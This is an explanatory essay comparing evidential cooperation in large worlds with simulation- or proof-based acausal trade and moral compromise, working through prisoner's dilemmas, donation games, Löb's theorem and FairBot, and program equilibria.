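# How evidential cooperation in large worlds differs from simulation-based acausal trade and ordinary moral compromise

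## What are evidential cooperation, acausal trade and moral compromise?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of rational choice. According to this proposal, an agent should give weight to the values of distant agents it can never contact, because its choice is evidence about what they choose. If agents who reason alike tend to choose alike, someone who decides to help distant strangers has reason to expect that strangers who reason similarly are deciding to help too.

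Evidential cooperation in large worlds is closely related to several other ideas. In acausal trade, two agents also cooperate without any contact, but each acts on a simulation, proof or other model of what the other does in return. In moral trade, parties with different moral views make an exchange that each judges better by its own view. Moral trade is one form of moral compromise, which covers any settlement in which parties with different values give weight to one another's values. Ordinary altruism and hedging against moral uncertainty (not knowing which moral view is right) can lead to much the same behaviour as evidential cooperation.

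### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Metamagical Themas*, by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player cares only about their own money. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, $1 instead of nothing if the other defects), but if both players reason this way, they get $1 each when they could have had $3.

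Now suppose the other player is a near-copy who thinks about such problems in the same way and differs only in small ways, such as a childhood memory or skill at basketball. The two players still cannot communicate. Whether their similarity changes the right choice depends on which of two theories of rational choice one accepts.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged only by what it causes. Let *p* be the probability that the near-copy cooperates. Nothing the player does now can affect the near-copy, so *p* is the same for both options. On average, cooperating is worth 3*p* dollars and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, dollars. Defecting is worth 1 + *p* dollars more for every value of *p*, so a follower of CDT defects.

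Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an act should be judged by what one should expect given that one performs it. Suppose the near-copy makes the same choice as the player nine times in ten. A player who cooperates should then expect $2.70 (0.9 × $3), while one who defects should expect $1.40 (0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $5). A follower of EDT therefore cooperates, and with these payoffs would do so whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

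The case for CDT, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that a good decision aims at a good outcome and not at signs of one. Cooperating is evidence that the near-copy will cooperate, but does not cause it to. Evidentialists reply with a case of perfect similarity. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), the paper that introduced ECL, Caspar Oesterheld asks the reader to imagine exact copies in exactly the same circumstances. If their thinking is deterministic, one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects. The player is in effect choosing between $3 and $1, and the argument that defecting is better "whatever the other does" relies on cases that cannot occur.

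Philosophers have not settled the matter. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would also take an open box holding $1,000. CDT favours taking both boxes and EDT favours taking one. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered leaned towards one box, 39% towards two, and 31% gave another answer (respondents could endorse more than one), according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Decision theorists lean much further towards CDT, with 73% taking both boxes and 21% taking one in the breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers survey results*, though only 48 answered. The question was also about boxes rather than copies, and Oesterheld, who rejects CDT, notes that some writers find the evidentialist intuition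 stronger in games of cooperation.

An experiment is unlikely to settle the dispute between evidentialists and causalists, because they disagree about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. If someone cooperates with an exact copy of themselves and does well, the evidentialist counts this as a success, while the causalist answers that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that defecting would have produced an even better result.

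CDT and EDT do agree in one kind of case. Suppose a CDT agent learns in the morning that someone will copy it overnight and that it will play against the copies the next day. It has a causal reason to commit to cooperating, since its commitment today will shape every copy. But Oesterheld points out that this only works for copies made after the commitment. It doesn't work for distant agents who already exist and do not descend from the agent that made the commitment, so a CDT agent cannot in general reach ECL by committing in advance. Other theories besides EDT can support ECL, though. Oesterheld stays neutral between several that give weight to more than causal effects, because most of them also favour cooperating with a near-copy.

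### A world with many agents out of reach

Near-copies are rare on Earth. People reason differently, and they usually know enough about one another that their own choice adds little to their predictions of how others will choose. Oesterheld accepts this and thinks the argument has few consequences for dealings between humans, but he proposes applying it elsewhere.

Oesterheld adds the premise that the universe, or a multiverse, contains a very large number of agents who can neither affect us nor be affected by us. He uses "multiverse" loosely enough to include a single infinite universe. This is the least exotic option, and he cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called a spatially infinite universe the simplest and most popular model. The premise could also follow from eternal inflation, a theory in which many universes form with different physical constants, or from the many-worlds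 interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted in the informal polls Oesterheld found. Only one of these theories has to be right for the premise to hold. All of them extend physics well past the region that anyone can observe, so the premise is a reasonable extrapolation that observation has not confirmed.

A large number of distant agents can make up for their weak similarity to the person choosing. A choice that is only slight evidence about any one of them may still be evidence that a great many of them, taken together, will act differently. This gives a practical reason to act as if the world is large. Oesterheld argues that someone who thinks it 50% likely that other civilizations exist should pay most attention to that possibility, because their choice matters much more if it is true. He makes an exception for people who care about average welfare,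 because they can influence the average most in a small world.

Agents must also care about what happens in places they will never see, because agents elsewhere can do nothing to benefit one that cares only about its own planet.

### The suffering reducer and the art lover

Oesterheld illustrates the proposal with two agents. The first cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a place where little of it is left. It can continue this work and gain 1 unit for its own values, or it can produce 100 units for agents elsewhere who care about other things, for instance by founding a society whose members live happily, make art and do science.

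A second, faraway agent cares about art and how interesting the world is. Her world is already full of interesting things, so adding more does little. It also contains a lot of misery that she has never had reason to address, including wars, loneliness, blood sports and the hardships of wild animals. She could relieve much of it while giving up little of what she values.

Oesterheld gives numbers only for the first agent. If the same numbers apply to the art lover's choice, and each agent's help benefits the other's values, the two face a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the suffering reducer's payoff by its own values, and the second is the art lover's payoff by hers.

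| | Art lover helps | Art lover serves her own values |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering reducer helps** | 100, 100 | 0, 101 |
| **Suffering reducer serves its own values** | 101, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each does better by serving its own values, whatever the other does, but both do far better if both help than if neither does. There are at least five ways the suffering reducer might come to help.

Under ECL, the reducer notices that agents who think as it does, some with very different values, face similar choices. If it helps, it should expect more of them to help too. It has no model of this particular art lover and doesn't need to know that she exists. Whether helping is worthwhile depends on how much more likely she is to help if the reducer does, but with 100 units at stake against 1, a modest difference is enough.

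Acausal trade requires agents to know more about each other than evidential cooperation does, but they may reason in quite different ways. Each agent has a model of the other, perhaps its complete source code, and adopts the policy of helping if and only if, according to its model, the other helps in return. This could create an endless loop in which each agent simulates the other simulating it, but researchers have shown that some programs can avoid this. Oesterheld observes that because acausal trade requires such detailed models, people usually discuss it only for superintelligent AI systems, whereas he recommends superrational cooperation to humans.

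Moral trade requires the two to communicate. Suppose they live on the same planet, and the reducer offers to support the arts if the art lover will work against blood sports. She agrees because the deal is better by her own moral view as well as the reducer's. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "moral trade" to mean this kind of exchange. Promises, contracts and the prospect of future dealings can hold them both to the deal. Agents who can never send each other a signal can't negotiate or enforce a deal in these ways.

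Unlike the reducer in the example, an altruistic reducer would value the art lover's goals for her sake, and would choose the 100 units even if it were certain that she would do nothing in return.

Moral uncertainty requires no second agent. Suppose the reducer is 90% confident that only suffering matters and gives a 10% chance to the view that art and flourishing are what matter. If the units of the two views are comparable, which is a large assumption, serving its usual cause has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the alternative has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10. It picks the alternative as a hedge against its own error. Oesterheld finds this similar in many ways to his own proposal, but under ECL an agent serves several sets of values because other agents hold them, not because its own moral intuitions conflict.

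### Where the names come from

Someone who saw only the reducer's choice could not tell which of these reasons lay behind it. Hofstadter had the same difficulty when he tried to find out whether people reason the way ECL requires. In his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in the 1985 book, he reported writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single choice, which would count against all nineteen others at the payoffs given above. Each person would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

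Hofstadter thought the answer was clearly to cooperate. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. Likewise, if reason alone determines what to do in the game, every rational player must make the same choice, so the players need only ask whether they would prefer a world in which all cooperate or one in which all defect. He called people who see this "superrational". Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated. One of the six had flipped a coin and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, so even the cooperative answers were poor evidence of superrational thinking.

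Oesterheld traces the argument for superrationality to papers by Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981, which predate the word. He reads the prefix "super" as meaning inclusive, as in "superorganism", although Hofstadter introduces superrational people as "more than just rational". In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher discussed the idea at greater length and called it subjunctive reciprocity. That label can mislead, since Drescher pointed out that an agent may have reason to help someone who can never help it back. The phrase "acausal trade" developed mostly in informal discussion.

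In 2017, Oesterheld combined superrationality with the large-world premise and named the result multiverse-wide superrationality, or MSR. Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses the newer name and credits the idea to the 2017 paper. The *Overview* of the literature from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group where some of the work took place, gives MSR as the former name. The new name has the advantage of not requiring a multiverse in the strict sense, but "evidential" unfortunately suggests that the proposal depends on EDT. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, ties the proposal more loosely to acausal decision theories in general, but doubts that it should guide what humans do.

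People probably confuse these three ideas mainly because they share vocabulary. Oesterheld writes of "gains from trade" and "compromise" among agents who never exchange or negotiate anything, and his favoured method for weighing different agents' values comes from the literature on moral uncertainty. He also allows that superrationality may be seen as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents don't need to model each other because they know their choices are linked.

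## How can agents cooperate through similar decisions without modelling each other?

An agent that relies on similarity needs to estimate how much more likely others are to cooperate if it cooperates, but it does not need to work out what any particular agent will do. It can then weigh that estimate against what it would give up by cooperating. Oesterheld explains this with a version of Hofstadter's game whose payoffs are easy to add up.

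Twenty players receive the same letter, and each answers C or D once, without communicating. A player who answers C gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, while one who answers D receives $5. Each player cares only about their own money.

| | The other nineteen cooperate | The other nineteen defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $38 | $0 |
| **Defect** | $43 | $5 |

As in the two-player game, a player who defects gets more whatever the others do, in this case exactly $5 more. But if everyone defects, each player gets $5 instead of the $38 they would get if everyone cooperated.

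The players also learn from the letter how the organiser picked them. In one version, they are all highly rational, so Hofstadter's argument from a single rational answer applies. In the other, they think about strange problems in similar ways. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, partly because no authority can vouch for the rationality of distant agents. But similarity comes in degrees, so the argument needs a way to determine how much is enough.

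### How much influence is enough

Suppose there are only two players, and each can either give the other an amount *b* or keep an amount *c*. Write P(C|C) for the probability that the other player cooperates if the first one does, and P(C|D) for the probability that the other cooperates if the first defects. A cooperator should expect P(C|C) × *b*, and a defector should expect P(C|D) × *b* + *c*. Cooperating is therefore better when

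*b*Δ > *c*, where Δ = P(C|C) − P(C|D).

Δ is the player's evidential influence over the other. If the two always choose alike, Δ is 1 and any *b* larger than *c* is enough to justify cooperating. Oesterheld also considers a case where the other player is 80% likely to make the same choice, whichever it is. P(C|C) is then 0.8 and P(C|D) is 0.2, so Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and *b* must be more than 5/3 of *c*. Someone who could keep $3 should cooperate only if doing so would give the other player more than $5.

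A high chance of agreement does not always mean high influence. If the other player is 90% likely to cooperate whatever the first player does, their choices will match 90% of the time when the first player cooperates. But Δ is zero, so the first player has no evidential reason to cooperate.

With twenty players, the influences add up. A cooperator should expect 19 × $2 × P(C|C), and a defector should expect 19 × $2 × P(C|D) + $5. Cooperating is therefore better when 38Δ > 5, where Δ is P(C|C) − P(C|D), or when Δ is above about 0.13. For example, if each of the others is 60% likely to cooperate when the player cooperates and 40% likely when the player defects, the expected payoff is $22.80 for cooperating and $20.20 for defecting. With only two players, cooperating would never be better, even with perfect correlation, because the player would give up $5 to gain at most $2.

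Oesterheld has no method for measuring Δ. He suspects that no simple principle governs how the decisions of different agents in different situations correlate, though he thinks people have fairly good intuitions about it. The equilibrium concept that Treutlein (2023) adapts for ECL in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* also leaves open how decisions correlate. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, each player does the best they can while treating the others' actions as fixed, and in a prisoner's dilemma this allows only mutual defection. Treutlein instead uses Spohn's "dependency equilibrium", a joint belief about what everyone does under which each player's action has the best expected result, given that the player takes it. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of this kind, but Treutlein proves that any outcome that makes everyone better off than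 a Nash equilibrium can be one too. The result shows that such cooperation is coherent, but a given agent's beliefs may still not support it.

### Small influences over very many agents

The threshold for Δ falls as more players join the donation game. With a thousand others, a Δ of 0.0025 is enough, and with a billion others, 2.5 in a billion is enough. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of distant agents do not correlate with us, since many will never have heard of superrationality. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 1 percentage point, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

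Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections*, argue that evidential cooperation differs from Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes a sacrifice for a minute chance of an enormous reward, because small influences on many agents can have a large total effect. On their account, an agent might shift every other agent's behaviour slightly, in which case the shifts add up. Or it might have a small chance of making a difference to each of them, in which case the total is still almost certain to be large if the chances are fairly independent. Oesterheld compares this second case to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. The box would almost certainly contain between 900 and 1,100 blue balls.

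The problem returns if an agent has a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing no one. Nguyen and Aldred think this is a likely view only for someone who is already very confident in CDT. But a more ordinary doubt, about whether distant agents reason about these problems as humans do, can lead to a similar view. This doubt applies to all of the agents, so adding more of them doesn't reduce it.

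The donation game also overstates the effect of having many players, because each player who cooperates benefits every other player. In another of Oesterheld's calculations, each of *n* perfectly correlated agents either benefits itself or benefits *k* randomly chosen agents. If they all choose to help others, each receives help from *k* agents on average, however large *n* is. If *k* is 1, the condition for cooperating is the same as for two players.

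Under ECL, though, agents help value systems rather than individuals. If the art lover in the earlier example relieves misery on her planet, every suffering reducer who cares about that planet benefits, much as every player receives $2 in the donation game. But when a suffering reducer turns to other causes, all the other suffering reducers lose out, and it has evidence that many of them are turning to other causes too.

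Treutlein applies this to the case where each agent's contribution simply adds to the total. With enough agents, what any one of them achieves for its own values is negligible beside what the others do. A compromise then benefits an agent if its gains from agents with other values outweigh its losses from agents who share its own, each weighted by how common it believes those agents to be. Suppose that 90% of the relevant agents are suffering reducers and 10% are art lovers, with the same payoffs of 100 and 1 as before. If all of them compromise, the suffering reducers' values gain 0.1 × 100 = 10 and lose 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The compromise would no longer benefit those values if art lovers made up less than about 1% of the agents. It would also be less attractive if, as DiGiovanni suspects, agents correlate much more with those who share their values. If that imbalance were too great, adding more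 agents would not make up for it, although large numbers can make up for influence that is uniformly weak.

Influence could be negative, so that cooperating makes some agents more likely to defect. Oesterheld doubts that this is common, because most people who learned that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated would raise their estimate of how many others do. Three agents also cannot all be opposites, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same. Oesterheld generalizes this by scoring cooperation as 1 and defection as 0 and averaging the covariance between pairs of agents, which measures how far their choices move together. Among *n* agents, this average can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero when *n* is large. He takes this as a reason to expect positive influence to dominate, but only a tentative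 one, because any one agent might be unusual.

### The reasons behind a choice

If one player's reasoning settles what all similar players do, a player called Dennis might try to take advantage of this by adopting the rule that everyone should cooperate except people called Dennis. But he makes this exception because he wants everyone except himself to cooperate, and a player called Dana has the same reason to make an exception for Dana. So if Dennis adopts his rule, he gets evidence that the other players are exempting themselves too.

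People routinely use the reasons behind one person's action to predict what another will do. If Anna bandages her wounded right arm to stop the bleeding, we expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to bandage his left arm rather than his right. Similarly, cooperating for superrational reasons is evidence only about agents who respond to such reasons. Oesterheld imagines a donation game against nineteen people who all make fun of superrationality, where cooperating would be pointless.

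A comment on Nguyen and Aldred's post raises a difficulty. If an agent is thinking about ECL and knows that an otherwise similar agent is not, its thinking may break the correlation it hoped to use. The two agents need to be similar in how they actually deliberate, including how they take their similarity into account. ECL therefore requires some reasoning about how others reason, even if it does not require a model of any one of them.

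Critics also object that EDT gives bad advice in medical cases. In an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gum-chewers die of throat abscesses far more often than other people, because carriers of a certain gene tend both to chew gum and to get abscesses. Chewing protects the carriers (89% of those who chew die, against 99% of those who don't), so it would be foolish to give up gum just to avoid evidence of having the gene. Oesterheld replies that the correlation here comes from a gene that influences the choice, whereas in superrational cooperation it comes from similar reasoning, and that several decision theories treat the two differently. He adds that EDT may recommend chewing gum anyway. The gene gives people an urge to chew, so if someone decides by thinking about the study instead, their choice may be weak evidence of whether they have the gene.

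### Helping agents who cannot help back

The agents whose choices correlate with an agent's own need not be the ones it helps. In Oesterheld's donation circle, each of six players has a successor. Answering C (cooperating) gives the successor $5, and answering D gives the player $2. A player who cooperates has evidence that their predecessor, who faces the same choice, is cooperating too. Here *b* is $5 and *c* is $2, so cooperating is worthwhile if the player's influence over the predecessor is above 0.4, whatever the successor does.

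Ordinary reciprocity could support cooperation in the circle only if the players met repeatedly. Each player could then copy what their predecessor did in the last round, so that a defection would eventually travel around the circle to the player who started it. But it would not get back to that player if anyone along the way failed to copy it, and a longer circle has more players who might fail. The evidential argument only needs each player's decision to be evidence about their predecessor's, so the length of the circle doesn't matter.

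The donation ladder has the same payoffs, but the players stand in a line. The first has no predecessor and the last has no successor, so donating can't lead to a benefit for the donor in return, however often they play. But the players don't know their positions. In a line of 100, each has a 99% chance of having a predecessor, and should cooperate if 0.99 × 5 × Δ is more than 2, which again requires Δ to be above about 0.4.

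Oesterheld expects many relationships between distant agents to resemble the ladder. A powerful civilization that spares a primitive one can expect nothing from it in return. But if the powerful civilization doesn't know whether a stronger one exists, its decision to spare the primitive one is evidence that a stronger one would spare it.

Differences in values can create the same structure. Oesterheld describes a man called Luca who believes that classical computation cannot produce consciousness, and so does not care what happens in purely computational universes. The inhabitants of those universes can't do anything there that matters to him, but they may care about his universe, where he can help them with little effort. Helping them gives him evidence that other agents, including some he cannot help, are promoting what he values.

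An agent can safely exclude those who don't cooperate superrationally, because every superrational cooperator knows that the exclusion won't affect them. Excluding some superrational cooperators too is riskier, because a civilization that ignores everyone too weak to repay it has reason to expect that stronger civilizations are ignoring it.

### What an agent has to know

An agent needs general beliefs about the population of distant agents rather than a model of a particular partner. It must believe that some of them reason as it does, and it must have a rough idea of what they value and be able to promote those values. In Treutlein's model, agents have probabilistic beliefs about how common different types are, where a type combines values and circumstances. It does not matter which individual belongs to which type. The same probabilities can also account for doubts about whether others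 are similar enough to cooperate.

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to join in and benefit:

1. It cares about states of the world, and not only about its own actions or state of mind. Oesterheld notes that people who live by moral rules usually meet this condition too, since someone who refuses to kill will often want to prevent murders by others.
2. It cares about what happens in places where other cooperators might be.
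3. Other agents can work out its values in enough detail to serve them. To act on ECL itself, it must also be able to work out some of theirs, or to influence later agents who can.
4. Other agents have the power to benefit its values. Oesterheld invents a species, the Namuhs, who reason well about these problems but care only about other Namuhs, who could not exist under our laws of physics. Humans could do nothing for them.
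5. Everyone does better by compromising than by going it alone. If a queen wants only paperclips and a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel, every ton that one spends on the other's goal is a ton lost to their own.

Working out the values of distant agents may seem impossible, and even small mistakes could matter. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, and that a future designed without some apparently minor part of them could be almost worthless. A world built by someone who left out boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever. Oesterheld thinks this goes too far, since even that world would be much better than one full of suffering, though he admits that his own values may influence this judgement. He adds that an agent practising ECL does not have to benefit any particular species. If the values that evolve across the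 universe fill a fairly continuous range, acting on a slightly wrong guess will still benefit somebody, but if they form small, isolated clusters, it might benefit nobody. He leans towards the continuous picture because, in a large enough multiverse, many variations on human cultures will exist somewhere.

Cooperation is also harder because distant agents do not all face the same two options. Oesterheld imagines three similar players who own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and have different tastes. They know one another's tastes and can send cake, but cannot communicate. Infinitely many exchanges would make all three better off, so a player who sends away some strawberry cake cannot easily tell how much vanilla to expect in return. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for a joint policy that every participant would expect to benefit from. To find one, he has to estimate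 how much influence the other participants think they have over him and over one another. This requires more than knowing that similar reasoners exist, and it brings back some of the modelling that ECL seemed to make unnecessary.

Similar agents can also find it hard to divide up a task. In one of Oesterheld's games, players win a prize only if exactly five of the twenty send in a letter. If they all reason alike, the best each can do is to send one with probability 1/4, which produces exactly five letters about 20% of the time. If each player has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back of the invitation, they could settle on an obvious rule without communicating, such as that numbers 1 to 5 should reply. Distant agents have few shared conventions, so Oesterheld considers his proposal more reliable for goals that need little coordination, such as increasing total welfare.

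### When knowing more removes the reason to cooperate

Knowing what other agents value makes it easier to cooperate with them, but knowing what they will choose can make it harder. Oesterheld illustrates this with a devious postal worker who can predict people's answers almost perfectly. When a player in the twenty-player game brings a postcard marked C to the post office, the postal worker tells them that eighteen of the others will defect and one will cooperate. The player can now expect $2 from the one cooperator either way, so switching to D would raise their payoff from $2 to $7. The prediction is much better evidence about the others than the player's own choice, so Δ is close to zero.

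Even a player who learned that all nineteen others would cooperate would do better to defect, getting $43 instead of $38. The information would benefit a player who alone had it. But the postal worker tells all the players what the others will do, so they all have the same reason to defect and end up much worse off. Oesterheld, adapting a remark by Paul Almond, sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

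The donation ladder fails in a similar way when players know their positions. Player 1 has no predecessor, so her cooperation cannot be evidence that anyone will help her, and she keeps the $2. Player 2 realises this and defects as well, since the only person who could have helped him will not. The same reasoning leads player 3 to defect, and it continues down the line until even player 42 defects, although player 41 is in almost the same position. Oesterheld suggests that players far from the start could avoid thinking about the chain and assume that their predecessors will choose as they do, but someone who has already followed the argument may not be able to do this.

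An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its particular situation. Before hearing the prediction or learning its place on the ladder, it would have chosen to cooperate in every case, because that choice would be evidence that similar agents had chosen the same policy. It therefore cooperates even after learning either fact.

### Why only sincere effort counts

In ordinary cooperation, agents benefit only when others see what they have done and respond to it, so they have a reason to advertise their good deeds, and to fake them if they can do so easily and convincingly. Oesterheld gives the example of governments that heavily publicize international agreements even when the practical gain is small.

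Under ECL, agents do not observe each other's actions. If an agent talks about cooperation but does little, it should expect similar agents to do the same, which will not advance its values. If it spends its time worrying about how others might cheat, it should expect them to waste their time in the same way. Oesterheld concludes that an agent can benefit only by sincerely trying to help.

Oesterheld's conclusion requires agents' decisions to correlate in how hard they try, as well as in whether they cooperate at all. If an agent believes that its decision to cooperate is evidence about whether others cooperate, but that its level of effort is not evidence about theirs, it has a reason to do the minimum.

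Agents practising ECL also don't need to check up on one another. A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's post contrasts this with prediction-based acausal trade, in which an agent usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating and benefits from learning a lot about it. In ECL, learning a lot about other agents may be harmful. The commenter suspects that this is because the two cases involve learning different kinds of things, which fits the postal worker example. An agent can help others more effectively if it learns what they value, but it loses any influence over them once it learns what they have chosen.

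## How does acausal trade through simulation or prediction work?

Acausal trade relies on a conditional policy of the form "I will do this for you if you do that for me." Agents who can talk make such a deal by exchanging offers and then checking whether the other side delivers. Acausal traders have to use their models of each other to infer both what the other would offer and whether it would deliver.

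In the earlier example, the suffering reducer and the art lover can each give the other 100 units or keep 1. Suppose the reducer's model predicts that the art lover will relieve the misery on her planet whatever the reducer does. The reducer then gets its 100 units either way, and would only lose 1 by helping her. If the model predicts that she will never help, the reducer would again lose 1 by helping her and gain nothing. The reducer therefore has a reason to help only if her help depends on its policy. She can't see what the reducer does, so her help can depend on its policy only through her own model of it. Both agents therefore need a model that predicts how the other would respond to different policies.

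The models need not be perfect. Suppose the art lover helps exactly when she predicts that the reducer will, and that she is right with probability *r* whichever policy it has. The reducer should expect *rb* if it helps and (1 − *r*)*b* + *c* if it doesn't, so helping is better when (2*r* − 1)*b* > *c*. If *b* is 100 and *c* is 1, being right 51% of the time is enough, but if *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, she has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. If she is right only half the time, the reducer has no reason to help, however large *b* is.

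A harder problem is that the agents are trying to predict each other. To predict what the art lover will do, the reducer has to work out what she expects it to do, which depends on what she thinks it expects her to do.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists study this problem with computer programs, whose decision procedures they can write down exactly. In a program game, two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses.

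In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to spend and managed by open-source AI. Both funds value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning up its own town at 3. If both clean up their towns, each gets 30,000 units by its own values. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000. But a fund that cleans up its town while the other gives to global warming gets 50,000, so each fund will spend the money on its own town unless it can make its gift conditional on the other's.

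If each program runs the other to see what it does and then responds in kind, neither ever produces an answer, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

The simplest solution is a program that compares the other program's code with its own, without simulating it, and cooperates only if the two are identical. McAfee and Howard both described programs like this in the 1980s, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of the code-comparing program form such a pair. Suppose each player can either cooperate, which gives the other player 3, or defect, which keeps 1. If both submit this program, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects.

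This equilibrium is very fragile. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would break it. So would writing one program as "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect" and the other as "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The copy-checking program cooperates because it has read its copy's code, so it is less like superrationality than it looks. A superrational player treats its own choice as evidence of what the other player will do.

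Looser checks of the text can be worse. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in about 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. A trader needs to know what the other program will do, and researchers have found two main ways to find out.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analyse a program called FairBot, which uses proof instead of simulation. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express statements about programs and proofs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot will never cooperate with a program that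 defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they play each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Most people expect both programs to fail to find a proof and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that without a hint all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

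The reason is a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the system could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, it could also prove the hypothesis itself.

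For the two FairBots, let P be the statement that they cooperate with each other.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Each FairBot then has what it is looking for, a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on what the two programs' code tells them to do, so the proof system can prove it. In other words, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
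3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Step 1 only establishes what would happen if there were a proof of P. Löb's theorem turns this conditional into an actual proof of P, which can look like getting a proof from nothing. The theorem's own proof relies on the fact that logicians can construct a sentence S that refers to itself and means "if S is provable, then P is true".

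- Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Combining this with what S means gives a proof of P.
- By step 1 above, if P is provable, it is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
- But that is exactly what S means, so we have just proved S.
- S is therefore provable, and it follows that P is true.

The proof covers both programs at once, so neither has to go first. The programs also don't have to be copies of each other, since two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms.

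When two agents each cooperate if the other does, mutual defection is as consistent as mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues explain that two FairBots cooperate because each acts on a proof that the other will cooperate. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect would defect against its own copy, for the same reason that FairBot cooperates with its copy.

The FairBot in this argument can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters, and defects if it finds no proof that the other program cooperates. Every stage of the argument must then fit within this limit, including proofs that other proofs exist. In an efficient proof system, the extra length this takes grows only about as fast as the number of digits in *k*, so every stage fits when *k* is large. Critch proves that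 two bounded FairBots cooperate when *k* is above some threshold. He extends this to differently written programs, as long as each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, and searches long enough proofs to allow for the length of the other's code. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

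FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it would do better to defect against them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

An acausal trader doesn't need to do anything in return for unconditional help. This may seem ungrateful, but the paper defends it with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a wider outbreak. It almost never does, so it in effect cooperates with its host whatever the host does, yet nobody would infect their friends in return.

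No program does best against every possible opponent, since someone could always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues also show that programs like PrudentBot fail to reach cooperation with certain more cautious versions of FairBot, because they can reason only a limited way ahead.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also stop the regress without proofs. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does.

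When two of these programs meet, the first either cooperates immediately or runs the second, which either cooperates immediately or runs the first, and so on. Each run has a chance of ε of ending the chain, so the chain eventually ends. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

To find how many runs this takes, let *R* be the average number, including the first. The first run always happens. With probability 1 − ε it starts another, which is in the same position as the first and so leads to *R* runs on average. This gives

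*R* = 1 + (1 − ε)*R*, so *R* = 1/ε.

If ε is 0.05, each player's program needs 20 runs on average. The number varies a lot, but it exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100).

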